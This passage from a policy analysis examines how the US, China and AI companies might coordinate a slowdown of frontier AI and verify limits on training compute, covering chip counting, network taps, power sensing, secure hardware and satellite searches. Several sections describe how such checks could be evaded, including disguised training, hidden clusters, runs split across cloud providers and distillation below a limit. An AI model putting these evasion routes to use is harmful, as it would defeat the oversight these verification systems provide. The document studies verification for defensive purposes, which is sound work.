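| 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

In the last row, a company gets 4 by restraining instead of 2.5 by racing if its rival restrains, and 0 instead of −0.5 if its rival races. Restraining is better either way, so the rivals no longer need to trust each other. Inspections between two equal powers can't achieve this, because the only punishment in the earlier examples was for the other side to start racing too, which doesn't deter a rival that already expects a race. If the regulator catches half of all violations, the punishment would have to be worth 5 to produce the last row.

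A fine of that size may be unrealistic for a company that expects to earn trillions from winning. Amodei's proposed law is more direct. As Parekh explains, government testers or licensed private ones could block a company from releasing a model and from continuing to train it. A regulator that can stop the run in time removes the reward for cheating, so it doesn't need a fine large enough to outweigh that reward.

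AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed within a jurisdiction, and suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good. An earlier plan from the group put international coordination first. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to pace their work, with little preparation. If that is right, something other than missing technology keeps American companies racing one another, although better tools could make the rules cheaper or stricter.

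Without such a law, the companies face an obstacle in antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition. A joint promise to delay new products can look like a cartel holding back supply. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Altman said that OpenAI didn't have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

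Both can be right, because they are talking about different acts. A company can delay its own training run without making an agreement with anyone, so it can't cite antitrust law as a reason to refuse. A promise to stop if a competitor stops is legally riskier, since regulators might treat the offer as an invitation to collude. This matters because two rivals in an assurance game need that kind of conditional promise. Katzke and Futerman suggest the same remedy for states, which have no antitrust authority above them.

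*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways to organise a pause after a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause in certain circumstances, or hire a single auditor to test all their models and agree that everyone will pause if any model fails. The fourth option is a law requiring the tests and the pause. A legal requirement avoids the antitrust problem most clearly, because each company would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its competitors. It would also cover companies that would not volunteer, whose absence could otherwise lead the rest to leave.

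### Evaluators inside the companies

Rival companies can also accept inspectors more easily when they share a government, since none of them has to admit a foreign power. Anthropic set out its terms for outside evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

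OpenAI then announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the organisation to delay publication.

METR now works inside both companies. It could in principle confirm to each that the other was keeping a promise without passing on technical secrets, as a trusted third party would in proposals for inspections between states. Neither company has announced such an arrangement. Amodei wants evaluators to verify that companies keep their safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help judge whether training methods produce well-behaved models. He doesn't list measuring compute among their tasks. Still, evaluators with desks, passes and company laptops should be able to find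 out whether a large pretraining run has begun, if their access covers the relevant records.

Karpf doubts that such evaluators will stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires bank supervisors and backs that requirement with large fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, so poorly paid evaluators would soon apply to join the company, and well-paid ones would depend on money from the industry they were checking. He thinks the result would resemble the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited it.

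Karpf was writing a month before Anthropic published its terms, which answer part of his criticism. They give Anthropic no veto, so an evaluator who finds a broken promise can now say so in public. But a company can withdraw access that it grants voluntarily, and it would be most tempted to do so when it had something to hide. A sudden withdrawal would at least warn its rivals, though Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq is a reason for them to interpret it cautiously, because the company might be protecting a trade secret.

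The government is partly involved through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that several AI companies signed with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explains, so the title doesn't mean that the signers agreed to limit superintelligence.

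Reuters (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. These promises can be verified in a simple way, by asking in January whether each company has hired an auditor. But none of them concerns compute, and a company could keep them all while training its next model as fast as it could. The auditors would become more important if Congress or the companies later adopted a limit on training, because they would already be in place to check compliance.

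The companies' aims also remain mixed. On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. It also praised commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, and called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. A company could hold all these views if it wanted a race up to a ceiling far above today's models. Inspectors would then have little to check until the companies came close to that ceiling.

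### The United States and China

No government has authority over Washington and Beijing, so the evidence about what they want matters more. The evidence on the American side mostly suggests a desire to keep a lead. Huamani and Chan write that the White House doesn't want to lose its edge over China, and they count Trump's resistance among the obstacles to slower development. Parekh writes that Washington dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as a hoax.

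Anthropic, the company that has called most prominently for pacing, also argues for staying ahead. In a paper with two scenarios for 2028, it argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI because whoever leads can shape the rules that govern the technology. It considers compute the most important ingredient and says democracies' main task is to avoid squandering their substantial lead in it. Amodei accordingly wants to maintain export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, while seeking an agreement on safety. Mowshowitz names three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

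Export controls are stronger evidence of what the United States wants than a speech, because they make American firms lose sales. They show that the country will accept those losses to stay ahead, and by themselves they fit a prisoner's dilemma better than an assurance game. But a country may also want a lead so that it can be careful. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. As Jervis argued about the hydrogen bomb, a state that could survive being cheated doesn't need to react to every suspicion.

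The United States could begin pacing its own companies without any assurance from China, but it could not continue indefinitely. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Suppose the proposed waiting period became American law, each wait delayed progress by its full length, and China didn't wait at all. By rough arithmetic, a six-month lead would be gone after two or three generations of models, and a twelve-month lead after four to six. The actual delay would be shorter, because companies could keep working with their older models during each wait.

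Amodei wants the agreement to preserve the American lead. He writes that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". China might not consider that fair, because a limit that slowed both countries equally would keep it in second place.

A country that is behind might still accept an agreement that kept it there permanently. In Aarne and Petrie's main example, where shared restraint is worth 1 to each side, a country with a 40% chance of winning an open race would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.54 from racing, so it would join if it valued being permanently behind under the agreement at more than 0.54. If it thought it was about to overtake the leader and had a 60% chance, it would want at least 0.81. Export controls make an agreement more attractive to China by lowering its chance of winning, but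 they may also put it off by convincing Beijing that Washington wants to use any agreement to hold China back.

Huamani and Chan report that Amodei ranks possible agreements by how hard they would be to reach. He thinks the easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping someone make biological weapons. A joint requirement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compares the limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side its deterrent.

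The agreements ranked later would also reveal more about the two governments. Neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, so both would probably keep the easiest agreement without inspections. A speed limit would reveal more because it would require each to give up progress it wanted. The comparison with missiles is also imperfect, since a fixed number of missiles can deter an attack for decades, while one side would still be ahead in a slower AI race.

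The two governments have taken one small practical step. When Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House moved to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed it. A hotline is useful to rivals in either game, because neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack. It could also help sustain a later agreement by giving a country accused of cheating a quick way to explain itself. But it is weak evidence that either government wants restraint, since both can use it while developing AI at full speed.

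In its official statements, China supports human control of AI but does not offer to limit its own AI work. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control and for systems that people can review, monitor and trace. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the use of technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt supply chains, which is how Beijing sees American chip controls. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and then US President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The rivals did agree on this, but it is unlikely that either had planned to let AI make that decision.

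This evidence isn't enough to say with confidence that the two countries are in an assurance game. Either government could have made most of its statements whatever it intended, and America's costliest policy is meant to keep it ahead. That doesn't prove they are in a prisoner's dilemma either, because a government in an assurance game that feared being left behind would act in much the same way until it had a reason to trust its rival.

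The American companies' delays do little to provide that reason. Beijing can't check them, it didn't choose the evaluators who might confirm them, and the US government didn't order them. The two governments would learn more about each other if each delayed one large, already scheduled training run by perhaps two months and let people both sides trusted confirm the schedule and the delay. Kydd's reasoning about intermediate stakes implies that the run would have to be important enough that only a government willing to stop would risk postponing it.

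## What can be checked about compute, and how surely

If the United States and China each postponed a large training run, each would want to know that the other had not carried out its run, either in its known data centres or somewhere else. A limit on training raises the same two questions. If A claims that it carried out no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP this year, B has to find out what A's declared chips did and whether A has enough undeclared chips to have broken the limit with them.

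*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a cheat would choose the check it was most likely to get past. The system is therefore only about as reliable as its weakest part. If B would catch 99% of false records at declared sites but only 40% of hidden clusters, the detection probability d in the deterrence argument is about 40%.

### Counting the declared chips

Counting A's chips puts a ceiling on the training it could have done. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which considers how cloud companies could report on their customers, uses this formula:

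Compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. If 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, run at 40% utilisation for 100 days, the formula gives about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a third of the limit.

For a small owner, the chip count may be enough to rule out a forbidden run. Someone with 3,000 of these chips could not reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year even at full speed. But an owner of a million chips could finish a run of that size in about three days at 40% utilisation, if all the chips could work on it together. Over a year at that rate, the chips would perform 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations, about 126 times the limit. B would have to account for more than 99% of their work to rule out a forbidden run, and an error of 5% in B's estimate would leave room for six.

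A developer could also split one run among several cloud companies, each of which would see only its own part. The export paper therefore suggests that these companies share information about their customers.

Inspectors could start counting chips at once. In the simplest plan in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. An agreement could instead use chips that report their own location. Such a chip answers messages from servers around the world, and the delay in each reply limits how far away the chip can be. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. This method needs no visits and reveals only roughly where a chip is, but it requires better chip security.

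Inspectors can't take apart millions of chips to see whether someone has altered them, but they can test a random sample. If they test each device with probability p, and A has altered n devices, the chance that they test at least one altered device is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because each altered device escapes with probability 1 − p, and A succeeds only if all n escape. If inspectors test one device in 1,000 and A has altered a batch of 1,000, they catch A with a probability of 63%. They would have only a 10% chance of finding one of 100 altered devices, but a 99% chance of finding one of 5,000.

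Sampling therefore suits large violations, such as a forbidden training run. At 40% utilisation, A would need almost 8,000 of the example chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, and more to finish sooner. If A had altered all of them to keep false records, testing one chip in 1,000 would almost certainly find at least one of them. This assumes that the inspectors choose at random from a complete list and that their test always recognises an altered chip.

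### Checking what the chips did

Many current designs build on a scheme that Yonadav Shavit published in 2023 in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Software built into each chip would occasionally log a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. A would keep a training transcript, a record of the data, code, settings and intermediate weights that produced each model. Inspectors would choose a sample of chips, read their logs and ask A for the transcript behind each snapshot. They could then repeat parts of the training to check whether the transcript led to the logged weights. A snapshot that A couldn't explain would suggest an undeclared run. Shavit also wanted to track chips from the factory, so that nobody could collect a large number outside the system.

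The scheme relies on software inside chips that A controls and may have designed. Newer proposals try to move the record-keeping outside the chips with network taps, which copy or record the data passing through a cable.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a tap on the links between a data centre and the outside world. The tap computes a hash of everything that passes through. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal them. B receives only the hashes, while A stores the data. Later, B picks some hashes at random, and A has to send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers repeat the work (recomputation) and check whether it gives the recorded result.

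Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive optical splitter, which is a piece of glass, divides the light in the cable carrying the hashes to B, so A can read the same signal and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a comparatively small amount for parts.

The sampling formula applies here too, with p as the share of records that are false and n as the number B checks. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. For the owner of a million chips, 0.1% of a year's compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the limit. So a few thousand checks could in principle give B the precision it needs. But B would have to select records in proportion to the compute they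 report, because a single false record might hide a whole training run.

Taps at the edge of a data centre don't show everything the chips inside are doing. Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop A from smuggling the results of an undeclared job out of the building, which is a weaker guarantee than showing that no such job ran. They also assume that someone guards the building against other means of communication.

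Taps between the servers would show more, but they would have to handle far more data. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to store samples or analyse the data as they passed. Taps between individual chips would require changes to some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

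Even if A were honest, B could rerun the same computation and get slightly different results, because chips round numbers as they calculate and may add them in a different order each time. *DiFR* (2025) describes a statistical test for inference that allows for this. B gives the declared model the same input and measures how far A's recorded output is from what the model should have produced. B then tests whether numerical noise could explain the difference, or whether A probably used another model, lower numerical precision or different settings. A stricter threshold catches smaller departures from the declared settings but makes B more likely to accuse honest operators.

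Checks on inference also help B verify a limit on training, because chips that are busy answering users have little time for anything else. If B can confirm the answers and estimate how much compute they took, it can subtract that amount from the chips' total capacity to estimate the most compute that could have gone to training.

To check a declared training run, B would choose two neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and repeat the training between them. B has to establish that the declared work leads from one checkpoint to the next, and that A couldn't have invented the record without doing the work. Requiring A to start from random weights and use the training data in a random order makes a false record harder to construct. Researchers have done only limited experiments with these defences. A random order is also impossible in forms of reinforcement learning where the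 model produces its own training data as it learns. OpenAI's largest planned run, which it put on hold in August, was a reinforcement learning run, so this gap affects the kind of training companies are now trying to pace.

B could also look for a hidden model by filling nearly all of the cluster's memory with random data and then asking for the data back. If the cluster returned everything, it had no room for a large undeclared model at that moment. It could still have held one an hour earlier or later. But a hidden run that B interrupted this way would have to reload its weights from storage, and a tap on the storage connection might record them.

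### Measuring electricity

A sensor on a chip's power cable works without access to A's code, data or models. Training and inference draw electricity in different patterns, so B may be able to tell them apart from outside the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using data on power, network traffic and how busy the chips were, though the chips' owners were not trying to hide anything. The paper adds that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

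*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two studies from 2026 that tested whether training could be detected when operators tried to disguise it. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training with 97% accuracy from a chip's electric current, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% using measurements from the chips themselves. Against some disguises that the software had not learned to recognise, detection fell to between 48% and 88% in the first study and to 43% in the second. An additional test in the first study raised detection to at least 98%.

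Kimpson tested software that learns what permitted work looks like and flags everything else, so B doesn't have to foresee every disguise. He put a sensor around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, running inference or training a model. The software learned only from the idle and inference recordings, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods containing forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When it monitored a whole day of recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

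These results are excellent, but they come from one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise after studying the detector. At the same false-alarm rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. B could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off alarms on many chips at once, but a harmless change in the work might do the same. An experiment on one chip can't show how often that would happen.

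The method also depends on B's recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, so B would soon have noticed the mistake. Recordings contaminated with some training were more dangerous, because the monitor could then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. B can test the monitor on known examples of training, but Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every kind of contamination. B would therefore need close control over the chips while making the recordings.

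Estimating total compute from electricity readings is harder than recognising training. Utilisation can vary from below 1% to about 90%, and no simple rule converts a power reading into a number of operations. Since B may have to account for more than 99% of a large owner's compute, power readings are more useful for choosing which chips to investigate than for proving the total.

B could also make large training runs impractical on chips that A says are only for inference. When many chips train one model, they must constantly exchange corrections to its weights, whereas answering users in text takes much less communication. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests connecting, say, 128 chips closely to one another while severely restricting the data that enters or leaves the group. By the earlier formula, 128 of the example chips alone would take more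 than 60 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors would have to check cables and network equipment but would not need A's code. The restriction will become less useful if developers learn to train models with much less communication between chips.

### Security features and guarantee hardware

The most direct evidence would come from the chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could produce a signed certificate for every job, listing the model, code and data. A related feature, confidential computing, could let B run an agreed test on A's private files and see only the result. Some AI chips already have versions of both features, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried some of them in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology nonprofit.

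A rival government would be a much more capable attacker than these features usually face. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Manufacturers often can't repair flaws in chips they have already made. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. B would also have to trust the companies that designed and manufactured the chips, which is especially difficult if those companies are A's own.

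Guarantee hardware would put the security features in a separate device. In the best-known proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a secure processor sits beside the AI chip in an enclosure that would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the job A declared. It could also enforce rules automatically by blocking forbidden connections or computations.

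*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that the strongest versions will need new hardware around the chip. It reports $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and another $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms more generally, which is very little for a device that would have to withstand a major power's intelligence services.

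### Looking for undeclared chips

All these methods begin with chips that A has shown to B. To find the others, B can start with the companies that make them. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and only one, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, they would have to search only for chips made before the agreement.

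That existing stock is large. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Of the 4.5 million chips it hadn't traced to a company, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of those are probably in ordinary use by unidentified owners, but B couldn't assume that.

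Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which are unusual for such a small building. In one test, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Electricity records also become less useful below that size. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use as much power as the smallest of these.

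The table shows what an observer might see and how long a hidden cluster would take to reach two possible limits. The times are again based on a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation. The lower limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is the strictest limit on training in the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares.

| Hidden chips | What an observer might see | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
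|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 290 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | An unusually large cooling plant | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | A major industrial site, difficult to disguise | 7 hours | 29 days |

So if A made no effort to hide its buildings, satellites would probably find any single site that could break the 10²⁶ limit within a year. They would be little help in checking the 10²⁴ limit. The first conclusion is also less certain if A hides its sites, because *How to Catch a GPU* can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Several smaller sites could also work together on one run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore favors tracking chips over searching for buildings, since a missing chip is a warning sign no matter where it went.

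Engineers, builders and suppliers may report a secret project that satellites miss. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. If each person in a secret project of 300 had an independent 1% chance of informing B, the sampling formula gives a 95% chance that at least one would. With 30 people, the chance would be only 26%. The real figures are unknown, and people's decisions are not independent, especially if their government has chosen them for loyalty and is watching them. AI agents that take over research work also reduce the number of people who know about a project.

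B could improve the odds by meeting A's employees regularly, letting them compare A's declarations with what they have seen, and offering rewards for reports of violations. Interviews might also reveal inconsistencies between the accounts of people covering something up. National intelligence agencies can search without A's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from such agencies.

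### Why an empty search proves less

When B checks declared compute, it can sample at random from a list and calculate how likely it is to miss a given amount of cheating. It can't do this for hidden clusters, because it has no list of them. It can search only the places it thinks of. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this an asymmetric burden of proof, because A could show that it has a hidden data centre by revealing it but can't show that it has none.

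A search that finds nothing still lowers B's suspicion, but how much depends on how good the search was. If B initially thinks there is a 20% chance that A has a hidden cluster, a search that would find one nine times in ten lowers that to about 2%, while a search that would find one only one time in ten lowers it to about 18%. B can measure how well its satellites find known data centres, but not how well they find the ones A has hidden most carefully, because those are missing from any sample B could use for the test.

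B can reduce the remaining doubt by asking to inspect more sites, but A might then have to expose sites unrelated to AI. Daley concludes that monitors will never prove that there were no undeclared runs. Governments will have to decide how large an undeclared run they must be able to detect, and with what probability.

### How ready the systems are

No single technique covers both declared and undeclared compute well, so researchers combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, two use external devices (network taps and sensors such as power meters), and three depend on people (whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence). Ideally, each layer could verify an agreement without the others.

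Several layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each had an independent 60% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 94% of the time. If all three failed because of the same weakness, they would still catch it only 60% of the time. The technical layers may share some weaknesses, since recomputation and analysis of sensor readings could both rely on the same secure cluster.

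Harack and colleagues rely more on such a shared facility. They propose a neutral data centre that both countries would build, inspect and guard. A's machines would produce hashes of their work, A would later send the full data to the neutral site, and programs there would test whether the work followed the rules. The hashes could come from confidential computing in existing chips or from new network devices. Harack and colleagues think both systems could perhaps run in parallel, which would give B two independent sources of evidence. They also assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so their design doesn't assume that every forbidden run happens in one huge building.

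*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* relies more on inspectors' access. Where a technical method isn't ready, inspectors can often do the checking instead if the inspected party lets them in. This makes an early agreement more feasible technically but harder politically, because that party has to reveal more.

| Design | What could start soon | What needs more work |
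|---|---|---|
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Taps, sensors and chip features that a state can't get around |
| Harack and colleagues | External devices, perhaps after several months of focused effort | Rules for data-centre computing, verifiable within about five years of serious work |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Physical inspections and cameras | Most other methods, which need years of research |

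The estimates are closer than they appear. Harack and colleagues say that governments could build external devices in months, but that a country could not verify rules on data-centre computing today. Designing a device takes less time than installing it on millions of chips and persuading a rival that it works. New security features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI compute.

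None of these designs has a reliable total cost estimate. The cost of a demonstration tap and the $120 billion for replacing chips are estimates for very different things. A system with a sensor on every chip would need millions of sensors, while one sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise. Lower precision could make the system useless for checking a limit below 1% of a large owner's yearly compute.

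Two pilots are combining parts of these designs. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's recomputation system, which uses network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo is also working on memory wipes, power analysis and ways to hash network traffic. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted verification equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results even when unfavourable.

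Amodo gave no results for either pilot when it described them in mid-2026. Kimpson's power measurements followed in November, but they tested one method on one chip, which Amodo hosts. A more demanding trial would hide forbidden jobs among months of normal work on thousands of chips and measure how many the verifier found, how many permitted jobs it flagged, and what private information it learned.

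Research between the two countries is at an earlier stage. On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published a paper by Chinese and Western researchers in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examine how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that each country could check, and discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. They write that some of the methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both sides can accept will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. Joint tests would be particularly useful for agreeing on error rates, since A has little reason to accept an accusation based on a false-alarm rate that only B has measured.

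## Whether compute still measures what rivals fear

Suppose B confirms beyond doubt that A trained nothing above 10²⁶ FLOP this year. B worries about what A's models can do, such as breaking into B's networks or helping A build better models. The finding reassures B only if A needs more than 10²⁶ FLOP to build a model that can do these things. That is becoming less likely because of better training methods, longer computation when a model is in use, further training after pretraining, and AI systems that do research.

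### What a fixed limit permits after two years

Better algorithms and data let developers train equally capable models with less and less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

The range is wide partly because developers often don't publish how much compute they used. Estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) run from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, depending on the family of models. The threefold rate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* comes from a 2024 study that covered only pretraining. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found a rate of 16- to 60-fold a year for models released from 2023 to 2025. A critic replied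 that this estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, but agreed that threefold was too low.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of f each year, then after t years a limit of L permits a capability that would have needed L × fᵗ at the start, and a capability that needed L at the start needs only L / fᵗ. The table applies this to a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP after two years.

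| Yearly fall, f | The limit now permits what once took | What once took 10²⁶ FLOP now takes |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3× | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10× | 10²⁸ | 10²⁴ |
| 50× | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10²² |

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, A could keep to the limit for two years and still gain as much as if it had trained with 100 times more compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Without any gain in efficiency, that growth would take almost three years to produce the same hundredfold increase. Together, efficiency gains and compute growth amount to 5.6 doublings a year. The limit would leave the 3.3 that come from efficiency, slowing A down by about 40%.

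The real slowdown might be greater. Some of the measured gains come from training small models on the output of larger ones, which doesn't raise the level of the best model. Others may come from algorithms that help more in larger runs, so their benefit would stop growing once runs stopped growing. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one such algorithm. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the Transformer. But Epoch AI points out that the paper extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸.

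Old capabilities also become easier to reproduce in secret. If the compute required falls tenfold a year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train takes 10²⁴ two years later, which a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could supply in 29 days. A and B would have to lower the limit a hundredfold to keep that capability out of reach, and the lower limit would be much harder to check. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks compute limits would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

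### More computation when a model is used

A can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute on each problem. The model can work through a problem in more steps, or try it many times and keep the best attempt. If it solves a problem one time in ten and can recognise a correct answer, 22 independent attempts give it a 90% chance of success. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that such techniques can greatly change how risky a model is without further training.

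Models trained to reason at length appeared in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way. The difference reflects both the longer computation and the extra training that taught models to use it, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

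Models are also getting cheaper to use, which is a separate trend from training efficiency. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. Cheaper chips and competition between companies account for part of the drop.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to isolate the technical gain. It uses the prices of models that anyone can download and run, since competition should keep those prices close to cost, and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. It found that the computation needed for a given score on graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, as Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. At that rate, the same chips could do about ten times as much work after two years.

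Barnett finds it reassuring that if a model becomes dangerous only with a very large amount of inference compute, it might need a cluster that inspectors are already watching. But *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that better algorithms would reduce this amount too, so a limit on inference compute would become outdated just as a training limit does.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation

OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training (the stages after pretraining) with a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A limit that counted only pretraining would miss post-training. A limit on all training would include it, but much of the compute in reinforcement learning is used to run the model as it attempts tasks, which can look like ordinary use.

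Outsiders can't measure this trend well because the companies publish little about post-training compute. Epoch AI cites a 2025 estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics benchmarks.

Distillation means training a smaller model on the output of a more capable one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Developers usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model, so a distilled model can fall far below a compute limit even though it depends on a training run far above that limit.

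The starting date of an agreement matters because if A had already trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, it could distil that model into many smaller ones without breaking a new limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. Distillation alone probably would not give A a more capable model than the original, so it does more to spread existing capabilities than to create new ones.

### AI systems that do AI research

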